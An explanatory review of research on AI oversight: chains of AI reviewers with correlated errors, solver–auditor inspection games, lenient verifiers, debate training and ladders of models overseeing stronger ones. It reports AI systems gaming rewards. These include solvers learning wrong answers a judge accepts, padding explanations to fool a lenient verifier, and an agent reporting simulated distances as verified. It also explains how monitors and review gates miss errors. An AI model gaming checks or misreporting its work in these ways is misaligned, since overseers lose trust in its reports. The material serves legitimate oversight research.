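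The argument doesn't apply to findings that can be rechecked without limit, such as a mathematical proof or the mass of the electron. Strulovici shows that purely selfish investigators can establish the truth in these cases as precisely as society wants. Each investigator earns a reward if later findings support his report and pays a penalty if they don't, and the amounts depend on how surprising the report was.

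The laboratories could also test their samples at the same time and earn a reward if their results match. The argument doesn't apply to that arrangement either, but the laboratories might agree on an answer beforehand, and somebody would have to monitor the authority that compares their reports.

Strulovici's other remedy is a few people who care about the truth, much like Hurwicz's intervenors. One investigator whom everyone knows to be honest can keep all the earlier ones honest, because their reports can be checked against his. If there is only a 10% chance that he is honest, rewards and penalties about ten times as large can have the same effect.

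Other people also have to believe that the investigator is honest. If they wrongly think he is corrupt, they will ignore his findings, and nobody can use those findings to discipline anyone else. The reverse mistake can be useful for a while, because a laboratory that wrongly believes the next one is honest has a reason to report truthfully, although the next one may still lie.

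## Several AI reviewers in a row

Companies increasingly have several AI models review another model's work before a person sees it. Reviewers trained on similar data may all accept the same wrong answer, even if nothing rewards them for doing so, so it matters how much their mistakes overlap.

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a system of this kind that their company, Isotopes AI, runs for customers. A user asks for an analysis, such as matching invoices to recorded expenses, and an AI model writes code to do it. One AI critic checks the code, another checks any charts, and a third compares the final output with the request. The critics run on different models from the one that wrote the code. Each can veto the work and send it back for another attempt, and the user sees only what the critics have accepted.

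### Later gates get the harder errors

The simple calculation for gates in series multiplies their miss rates, which assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Han drops this assumption. Let p be the chance that the writer's answer is right, and suppose for now that the gates accept every right answer. Each wrong answer has its own probability a of getting past a gate. For an obvious slip, a might be 5%, and for a subtle mistake, 90%.

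A wrong answer gets past k gates with probability a^k. Let m be the average of a^k over all the wrong answers. Then a share p of all answers is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)m is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

If every error had the same a, m would shrink by the same factor at each gate. When a varies, m shrinks more slowly, because the errors that survive the early gates are mostly the ones that gates tend to miss.

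For example, suppose that out of 100 wrong answers, 75 are easy to catch and get past a gate 10% of the time, and 25 are hard to catch and get past it 90% of the time. The first gate misses 30 of them on average, about 7 easy ones and 23 hard ones. The second gate is just as good, but it misses 21 of those 30, or 70%. The third misses 87% of those 21.

In Han's example, half of the writer's answers are right and each gate on its own misses 30% of errors. The correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3, so a second gate passes 51% of the errors that the first one passes. The last column follows from Han's formula.

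| Gates | Accepted answers that are right, if gates err independently | The same, with a correlation of 0.3 | Share of remaining errors that the last gate misses, with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

An engineer who tested one gate and assumed independence would expect ten gates to let through about six wrong answers per million accepted. The real figure would be 18,000 per million. Going from five gates to ten cuts the share of wrong answers by a factor of 2.6, while the engineer would expect a factor of about 400.

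The Isotopes AI data show a similar drop between layers. The critics or the user found a problem in 392 of 522 customer sessions. The code and chart critics dealt with 344 of these, or 87.8%. The output critic then dealt with only seven of the remaining 48, or 14.6%, and users rejected the other 41.

This fits Han's account, but the output critic also looks for different things, so the errors it had to catch may have been harder for other reasons. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues multiply the two layers' miss rates and note that the result matches the share that users rejected. This can't test whether the layers are independent, because the second rate covers only errors that had already passed the first layer. The counts also leave out errors that users didn't notice.

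### Errors that no gate catches

Some errors may fool every reviewer in a family of similar models every time. If these make up a tenth of all errors, m can never fall below 0.1. With half of the writer's answers right, the share of accepted answers that are right can't rise above

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90.9%

however many gates the company adds. A better writer does raise the limit. If the writer is right 90% of the time and the blind spot is still a tenth of its errors, the limit is 98.9%.

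Han proposes measuring the overlap by having a reviewer judge each of the writer's known errors several times. The errors have to be the writer's own, because a reviewer that is good at catching other models' mistakes may still miss the writer's. Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation.

The limit is much harder to measure. Han simulated one case in which a tenth of errors always pass, and another in which the same tenth pass each gate 97% of the time. The two cases looked almost identical with five verdicts per error, and telling them apart took about 50. The difference may hardly matter in practice, since stopping nine tenths of the errors that pass 97% of the time would take 76 gates. Han has tested these methods only on simulated data.

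### When another gate makes things worse

Real gates also reject some right answers, so a long chain can do harm. Suppose a writer produces 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Each right answer has an 80% chance of passing each gate. Ninety of the wrong answers each have a 10% chance, and the other ten always pass.

| Gates | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
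|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 19 | 81% |
| 2 | 64 | 11 | 85% |
| 5 | 33 | 10 | 77% |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 52% |

The third gate stops about one wrong answer and 13 right ones. After that, the only wrong answers left are ones no gate will catch, but each additional gate still rejects a fifth of the right answers that reach it.

Han gives a more general version in which right answers also vary in how easily they pass. Adding gates eventually lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if right answers that almost always pass are scarcer than wrong answers that almost always pass. In his example, a gate accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share rises from 69% with one gate to 78.7% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. The independence formula predicts almost 100% for twenty gates.

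In a system that keeps retrying, false rejections seem to do more than waste time, contrary to Han's view. If each attempt starts fresh, every rejected right answer gives the writer another chance to produce a wrong answer that passes, so the table above applies to these systems too. Retrying is safer when the critics' comments improve the next attempt, as Isotopes AI intends.

### How much AI models' mistakes overlap

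A model that reviews its own work might share all of its mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models by planting the same error either in the model's own half-finished answer or in the user's message. On average, the models corrected the error 64.5% less often when it appeared to be their own. At that rate, a model that fixed 80% of the user's errors would fix only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its own errors 41.4% less often.

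Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the shortfall, so the models were often capable of fixing the mistake. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting an error. Newer "reasoning" models are trained on examples that contain many corrections, so their shortfall is presumably smaller.

Tsui's 64.5% figure is the gap between two success rates on errors that Tsui planted, not, as Han says, the share of models' own errors that survive self-checking. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh session may therefore catch few of a model's real mistakes, perhaps because the model often lacks the knowledge to recognize them.

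Different models also share mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use a different model as the reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

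Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, which might explain some of the link between agreement and accuracy.

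Still, agreement on wrong answers matters when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues tried using a single model's answers as the answer key. That model marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also marked down models that were better than it was.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models err together. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

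k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

where c is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. (A company would need some correct answers to find out which judge is best.)

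Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, they counted as 2.0. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as four to six.

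### A second review by a different model

These results leave open whether a company should give a second review to the same model or a different one. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces. Song ran 900 review sessions using Opus and three models from other companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

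In the main comparison, an Opus review in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Opus reviews together found 64 (42.7%). Even the mixed pair overlapped more than chance would predict, because independent reviews with the same success rates would have found about 96 errors together.

The difference between 56.7% and 42.7% is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that chance could easily explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model but a weaker one, did no better than Opus on its own.

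The measurements have problems too. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and it gave credit for the right line number even if the comment described something else. Song didn't check the matches by hand. The program also looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of what Opus found.

The records of the Opus reviews contain no raw output to check them against. Song threw out one run of a related condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The headline result also uses one of the best runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Opus pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Mixed pairs always did better, but a matching program biased against Opus could have affected every run.

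The best choice may also depend on the work. On the tutorials, every arrangement with a different model scored higher than every arrangement with Opus alone, but on code, the fresh Opus review scored highest. Song's results give some support to adding a strong model from another company, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the model being different.

A company could instead put another AI above the reviewers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models review research papers containing 145 planted errors, all detectable by a careful reader. On average the models found 12.1% of the errors. When Alharbi told them to check the numbers, figures and claims against one another, they found 22.2%. With the ordinary instructions, neither model caught any error that reversed the direction of a trend, which looks like a shared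 blind spot.

An AI editor then received the whole paper and its reviews and decided whether to accept the paper. It could have checked the reviews against the paper, but its decisions agreed with the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6. That rule probably accepted almost everything, because the AI reviewers gave average scores of 7 to 8 even to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected.

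### Choosing what to check

Another way to use a limited budget is to check fewer cases and choose them well. Split votes seem the natural place to start, since disagreement suggests an error. In Kohli's main test, the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where it split and 9.1% of those where it was unanimous.

But if several models rely on the same faulty document, they may agree on the same wrong answer. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) work out when this reverses which cases should be checked first. In their setup, nine AI workers vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure makes every worker much more likely to be wrong. A verifier that is wrong only 2% of the time can check about a quarter of the cases and replace the majority's answer with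 its own.

| Each worker's error rate in a shared failure | Wrong verdicts with no checks | Random checks | Closest votes first | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 9.06% | 7.93% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.41% | 9.98% | 6.73% |

In the second row, the verifier should check the unanimous votes first. The workers are unanimously right in about 12.1% of all cases (0.9 × 0.8^9) and unanimously wrong in about 3.9% (0.1 × 0.9^9), so 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. If the error rate during a failure were 80% instead of 90%, only 10% of unanimous votes would be wrong.

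The verifier also needs to be free of the shared failure. If it relies on the same faulty document and always gets those cases wrong, checking every case in the first row gives 11.80% wrong verdicts, slightly more than checking none. These figures come from an exact calculation on an invented model. To choose an order in practice, a company would need to check samples of both close and unanimous votes and see which are wrong more often.

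Checkers can also look in the wrong part of the work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full logs of 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

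Noticing a problem often didn't help either. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

The AI annotator concluded that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. This is only the annotator's opinion, since Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks with a judge. They also had no second human annotation to compare with the AI's, although in 59% of the runs with earlier human labels, the AI placed the start of the error within one step of where those labels did. Because they studied only failed runs, the results don't show how often a judge would interrupt runs that were going well.

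### The person who approves last

At Isotopes AI, 75% of sessions needed at least one correction. The extra attempts used 38.6% of the computing credits in those sessions, mostly in the 109 sessions that needed six or more. Users then accepted 92.1% of all sessions.

This figure measures approval, though Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call it a success rate. They also tested the system 20 times on an invoice task with a known answer, and it was right 18 times. In the other two runs, a wrong answer got past every critic, and a busy user might well have approved it.

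Approving everything is also a hard strategy to beat. In Han's five-gate example, 95.3% of the accepted answers are right, so a person who approves them all is right 95.3% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors does better only by wrongly rejecting fewer than 2.5% of the right answers, counting both kinds of mistake equally. The remaining errors are rare, which makes people more likely to miss them, as in baggage and breast screening, and they are also the ones that the earlier reviewers found most convincing.

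In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge an AI that they know is usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, so they would have done better to accept its direct answers.

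The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. They saw an AI's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time. After the research, they were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Giving half of them a list of AI-written questions to investigate didn't help.

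These people weren't experts, and the AI models were old versions of GPT. An experienced engineer reading code might do better. But newer models are right more often, so reviewers have even more reason to trust them and fewer mistakes to learn from.

Showing people arguments for each possible answer may help a little. In the first study, half of the participants read AI-written arguments of this kind before they began. They moved less toward the AI's answer than the other participants did and were right more often when the AI was wrong, though their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better. Some participants also caught errors by questioning the AI until it contradicted itself, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

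People may add more when they know something that the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone, and found that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to that result. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report similar evidence from the Isotopes AI sessions. The work that users rejected had often met the request as written but not what the user meant, or had mishandled an unusual case in the user's field. The critics didn't have the information they needed to catch these problems.

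## An AI solver and an AI auditor trained together

The AI reviewers described so far were no longer being trained, so catching or missing an error didn't change how they reviewed later work. Developers can also train a reviewer alongside the model whose work it reviews. Each model then adapts to the other, much as a factory and its auditor do.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that a model has an incentive toward a behavior when reinforcement learning makes that behavior more frequent. In reinforcement learning, a program has the model attempt a task several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to produce more attempts like those that scored above average. If confident wrong answers score well, the model will produce more of them, even if it doesn't reason about rewards.

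### The inspection game

During the Cold War, the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should check for cheating on an arms agreement, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In the version that von Stengel describes in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016), there are more periods than inspections, and the other side plans to cheat at most once and can count the inspector's visits.

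For example, suppose the inspector has one visit over two days. If he always visits on the same day, the other side will cheat on the day he doesn't come. If undetected cheating gains 1 and getting caught loses 1, he should go on the first day with probability 1/3. The other side then expects to gain 1/3, whether it cheats on the first day or waits and cheats on the second only if the inspector has already come.

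In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) concluded from a simpler game between drivers and the police that raising the fine for speeding doesn't reduce speeding in the long run. Drivers slow down at first, so the police have less reason to patrol. The police then patrol less, and drivers speed up again. When the two sides settle, drivers speed as often as before and the police patrol less.

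Agarwal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two AI models. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides which answers to check. Let h be the probability that the solver is honest, meaning that it behaves as the designer wants, and a the probability that the auditor checks an answer. Misbehaving brings the solver an extra gain G. If the auditor checks, it also costs the solver D, the gap between the rewards for a good verdict and a bad one. The solver does equally well either way when a × D = G, which gives

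a = G / D

Each audit costs the auditor C. The auditor earns R if the answer was bad, and pays a further F for a false alarm if it was good. On average an audit earns (1 − h)R − hF − C, which is zero when

h = (R − C) / (R + F)

No other equilibrium exists. If the auditor checked more often than G/D, the solver would always be honest, and audits would only cost the auditor money. At a lower rate, the solver would always misbehave, and the auditor would gain by checking everything.

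With a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm cost of 2, the solver is honest 9/12, or 75%, of the time. With a gain of 1 and a penalty gap of 4, the auditor checks 25% of answers. The table shows what happens when the designer changes one number at a time.

| Rewards | Solver is honest | Auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 25% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 8 | 75% | 12.5% |
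| Gain from misbehaving halved to 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Catch reward doubled to 20 | 86% | 25% |
| False-alarm cost cut to 0 | 90% | 25% |

Harsher penalties increase the share of answers that are bad and unchecked, from 18.75% (25% × 75%) before the gap doubles to 21.9% (25% × 87.5%) afterward. To make the solver more honest, the designer has to change what the auditor earns. The 25% error rate is the auditor's break-even rate, as in the verifier's dilemma, except that the cost of checking also includes false alarms.

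People seem to behave only partly as this theory predicts. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which revises Tsebelis's game using mostly British findings about crime, also concludes that severity may affect offending.

The result also requires an auditor who is free to check less. If the designer fixes the audit rate at 25% and doubles the gap to 8, misbehaving gains the solver 1 and loses it 2 on average, so honesty is always the better choice. Von Stengel proves something similar for a version of Dresher's game. An inspector who commits to a random schedule in advance does better than one who doesn't, because the other side then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. The 20% back-check rate in Gujarat was a commitment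 of this kind.

### Why the rewards keep changing

Ideally, the solver would always be honest and the auditor would never need to check. This is not an equilibrium, because a solver that nobody checks gains by misbehaving.

Training may not settle at 75% honesty and 25% auditing either. Suppose the auditor checks 30% of answers. At that rate the solver gets more reward for honesty, so training makes it more honest. Once the solver is honest more than 75% of the time, auditing lowers the auditor's average reward, so training makes the auditor check less. When the audit rate falls below 25%, the solver again gets more reward for misbehaving, and the two models can keep repeating this cycle.

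Models change gradually, though, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards while the models are still adapting, to try to keep both models near the state the designer wants. A program called the controller trains both models for a while under one set of rewards, scores the results by the designer's values, and then picks the next set. There is no proof that this process converges.

### The coding experiment

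Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. One copy, the solver, read a programming problem and either wrote Python code or declined to answer. A second copy, the auditor, read the problem and the code and either declined or wrote one test that it expected the code to fail. The benchmark's own tests showed whether the code was right. The 3,609 training problems came from the public collections HumanEval+, MBPP and APPS, with about 91% from APPS.

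The designer assigned a value of 1 to correct code that the auditor left alone, 0.5 to wrong code that it caught, 0.1 to declining to answer, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to wrong code that it missed. In each of 80 rounds, the controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had recently scored well but still trying the others. One set, for instance, gave the auditor 1.7 instead of 1 for catching wrong code, and another gave the solver more for declining to answer.

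Three comparison runs used fixed rewards and the same number of training steps. Agarwal and colleagues count a "hallucination" whenever the solver submits wrong code instead of declining. The last column of the table gives the hallucination rate on 200 problems held back from training, which was 61.9% before training.

| Training | Solver's reward for declining | Solver's reward for wrong code nobody catches | Hallucination rate |
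|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 0.1 to 0.55 | −0.55 to 0.35 | 28.6% |

The final rate of 28.6% is 52% lower than that of the best comparison run. On 400 contest problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75%, 32% lower than the 84.0% for the run with right-or-wrong rewards.

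Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. A model can overdo this, because it can avoid all hallucinations by never answering. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the held-back problems. The solver with changing rewards was more selective. When they forced it to answer every problem, it was wrong on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 99% and 85%.

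But the untrained model was also wrong on about 85% of LiveCodeBench. The solver seems to have learned which of those problems to decline, without learning to solve more of them. By the designer's values, it did worse on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model. A caught bug is worth 0.5 and a declined problem only 0.1, so a solver that declines often can lose points even when it declines the right problems.

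It is also unclear whether the improvement came from changing the rewards. In all three comparison runs, the solver got the same reward for wrong code that nobody caught as for declining. In two of them, it was never penalized for wrong code. Across the controller's eight sets of rewards, the reward for declining was on average about 0.16 higher than the reward for uncaught wrong code. A fairer comparison would have used a fixed set of rewards that also favored declining over uncaught wrong code.

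The controller also used each set 8 to 11 times in 80 rounds, which is close to an even rotation, and its final estimates of the sets' values were nearly equal. Rotating the sets at random, or training on their average, might have worked just as well.

The run with default rewards looks most like the inspection game. Partway through, at round 46, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the code, and most errors got through. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved, leaving the auditor too little reason to look. But about 60% of the solver's answers to the held-back problems were still wrong at the end of the run, so there were still many errors to catch. The auditor may instead have stopped testing because it lost 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for staying silent about wrong code.

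Each of the main results comes from a single training run with one small model, on tasks where running tests reveals the right answer. For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, sending a judge every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. With a reliable judge, harsher penalties do work here, because neither model can lower the random share. The judge can also expose an auditor that doesn't flag errors.

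Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits on a simulated trader and risk manager, both running on GPT-4.1. Checking a few randomly chosen claims kept bad approvals about as rare as full audits did, but bad approvals were rare at every audit rate they tried. They conclude that requiring the trader to state its reasons as checkable claims mattered more.

### A reviewer that knows the error rate

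A trained model can also respond to incentives stated in its instructions. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with briefs that contained nine figures from company filings. One AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote the drafts, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them. It could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client counted as 10 hours.

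A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and saves 600 minutes if the draft is wrong. The break-even error rate is 27/600, or 4.5%. A reviewer choosing between a full check and none should check every line only when the error rate is higher than that.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it did indeed check either every line or none in 96% of reviews. At error rates of 10% and above, it always checked every line. At 5%, it did so in only 54% of reviews, although a full check was slightly better than none. At 2%, it still looked something up in about a quarter of reviews.

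Near the threshold, a partial check would have been better than a full check or none. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves an expected loss of 20.4 minutes, for a total of 23.4. The total is 27 minutes with a full check and 30 with no check. The reviewer almost never stopped partway, but it lost only a few minutes per draft as a result.

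False information about the error rate did much more harm. In another part of the test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, below the break-even rate. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 9 of the 40 briefs. When the reviewer had the true rate, none did. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors.

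A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected every error that a lookup exposed, so the false rate made it check less but did not impair its judgment. A drafting system that reports its own error rate could therefore weaken the review just by understating that rate.

A trustworthy error rate has to come from checking. Lijo calculates that a checker would have to review about 67 drafts and find them all correct to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% are wrong.

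Lijo also has a theory of longer searches, in which a checker can always keep looking, and its main result resembles Tsebelis's. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is above 5/590, or 0.85%. A sensible checker stops when the chance falls to that level, whether the drafter started out wrong 30% of the time or 2%. A better drafter therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, unless its own error rate is below 0.85%. The experiment couldn't test this, because nine lookups caught every planted error.

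The test covers only one reviewer model, which did arithmetic with prices given in its instructions. When Lijo told it nothing about the drafter's error rate, it checked every line of all 20 drafts.

### When the verifier is too lenient

When a checker, usually called a verifier in this role, accepts a bad answer during training, it also makes similar answers more frequent. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifiers' errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. With a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of f, the average reward for right answers is only 1 − m − f higher than for wrong ones. If both rates are 20%, the training signal is 60% of full strength.

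Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which a verifier for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. Another experiment in that paper used a verifier that accepted any number close to the right answer. When the researchers halved the accepted range and put all of it on one side of the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse. The lopsided range apparently pushed the model toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

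*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers that overrate work with verifiers that underrate it. The researchers used rules that allow or block an action depending on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A program can work out exactly which features decided each case. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions by citing those features. A faulty verifier set the rewards, and an exact one separately scored the same explanations.

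When the exact verifier set the rewards, the average score rose from 0.731 to 0.871. One lenient verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. Under this verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The lenient verifier scored the final explanations at 0.940, but their true score had fallen to 0.667.

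To compare verifiers fairly, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of ranking error, verifiers that overrated work lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as those that underrated it. By the researchers' formula, a verifier that misranks 20% of pairs lowers the true score by about 0.36 if it overrates work and 0.15 if it underrates it, provided that every training step has some effect.

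They suggest that a lenient verifier rewards a bad habit the model can easily adopt, so training strengthens it. A strict verifier fails to reward some good work, which wastes training but teaches the model no bad habit.

The figure of 2.3 is a rough estimate from 13 training runs, and the data are consistent with anything from 1.7 to 7.3. When the researchers repeated the work with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with a range from 1.0 to 10.5, and the lenient verifier did less than half as much damage. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size.

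*Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise finds that false acceptances often do more harm than false rejections when 1 − m − f is the same. But Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejections did more harm on school math problems. Leniency is probably most harmful when it gives the model a repeatable trick to learn, which random errors don't do.

One way to protect a lenient judge is to train a critic to argue against the solver. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with much more capable models. They trained one Gemini model to play both solver and critic on math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge gives the solver a score between 0 and 1, and the critic gets the remainder. This critic can always gain by objecting, whereas an auditor in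 the inspection game loses money by checking a solver that is nearly always honest.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% during training and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver was trained on the correct answers, which would be impossible for tasks where nobody knows them.

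The critic also earns its reward for convincing the judge when the solver is right. In early runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also leaves the critic less room to explain a real error.

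## A ladder of AI models, each overseeing a stronger one

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, a weaker model judged a stronger one. Some researchers hope to repeat this arrangement many times in a ladder, where people approve the first model and each approved model oversees a somewhat stronger one. Because each overseer faces only a small gap in ability, people might end up with a trustworthy system far more capable than anything they could judge themselves, though they would have seen very little of the process.

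### Early versions of the ladder

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to several copies of the current AI model. The developer then trains the model to produce by itself the answers that the person and the copies produced together. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model, and together they produce better answers for further training.

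They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a simple program, rather than a person, split up the questions, so the tests don't show whether people could split up messy real problems.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a similar method, recursive reward modeling, in which each trained model helps a person evaluate the next one. For example, someone training a model to write fantasy novels wouldn't have to read every draft, because earlier models could summarize the plot and check the grammar. The paper left open whether one model's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, the argument for the ladder's safety would work like a proof by induction, in which the first model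 is sound and, whenever one model is sound, the next is too.

The peer-grading tree has such a proof because a large enough penalty holds every level to the same error rate. Nobody has an equivalent proof for the ladder. The induction fails if each model is even slightly less sound than the one before.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes an early test with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A small model, the teacher, chose moves for chess puzzles, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on those choices. They measured how much the student closed the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached if trained on correct answers. The student could close more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers.

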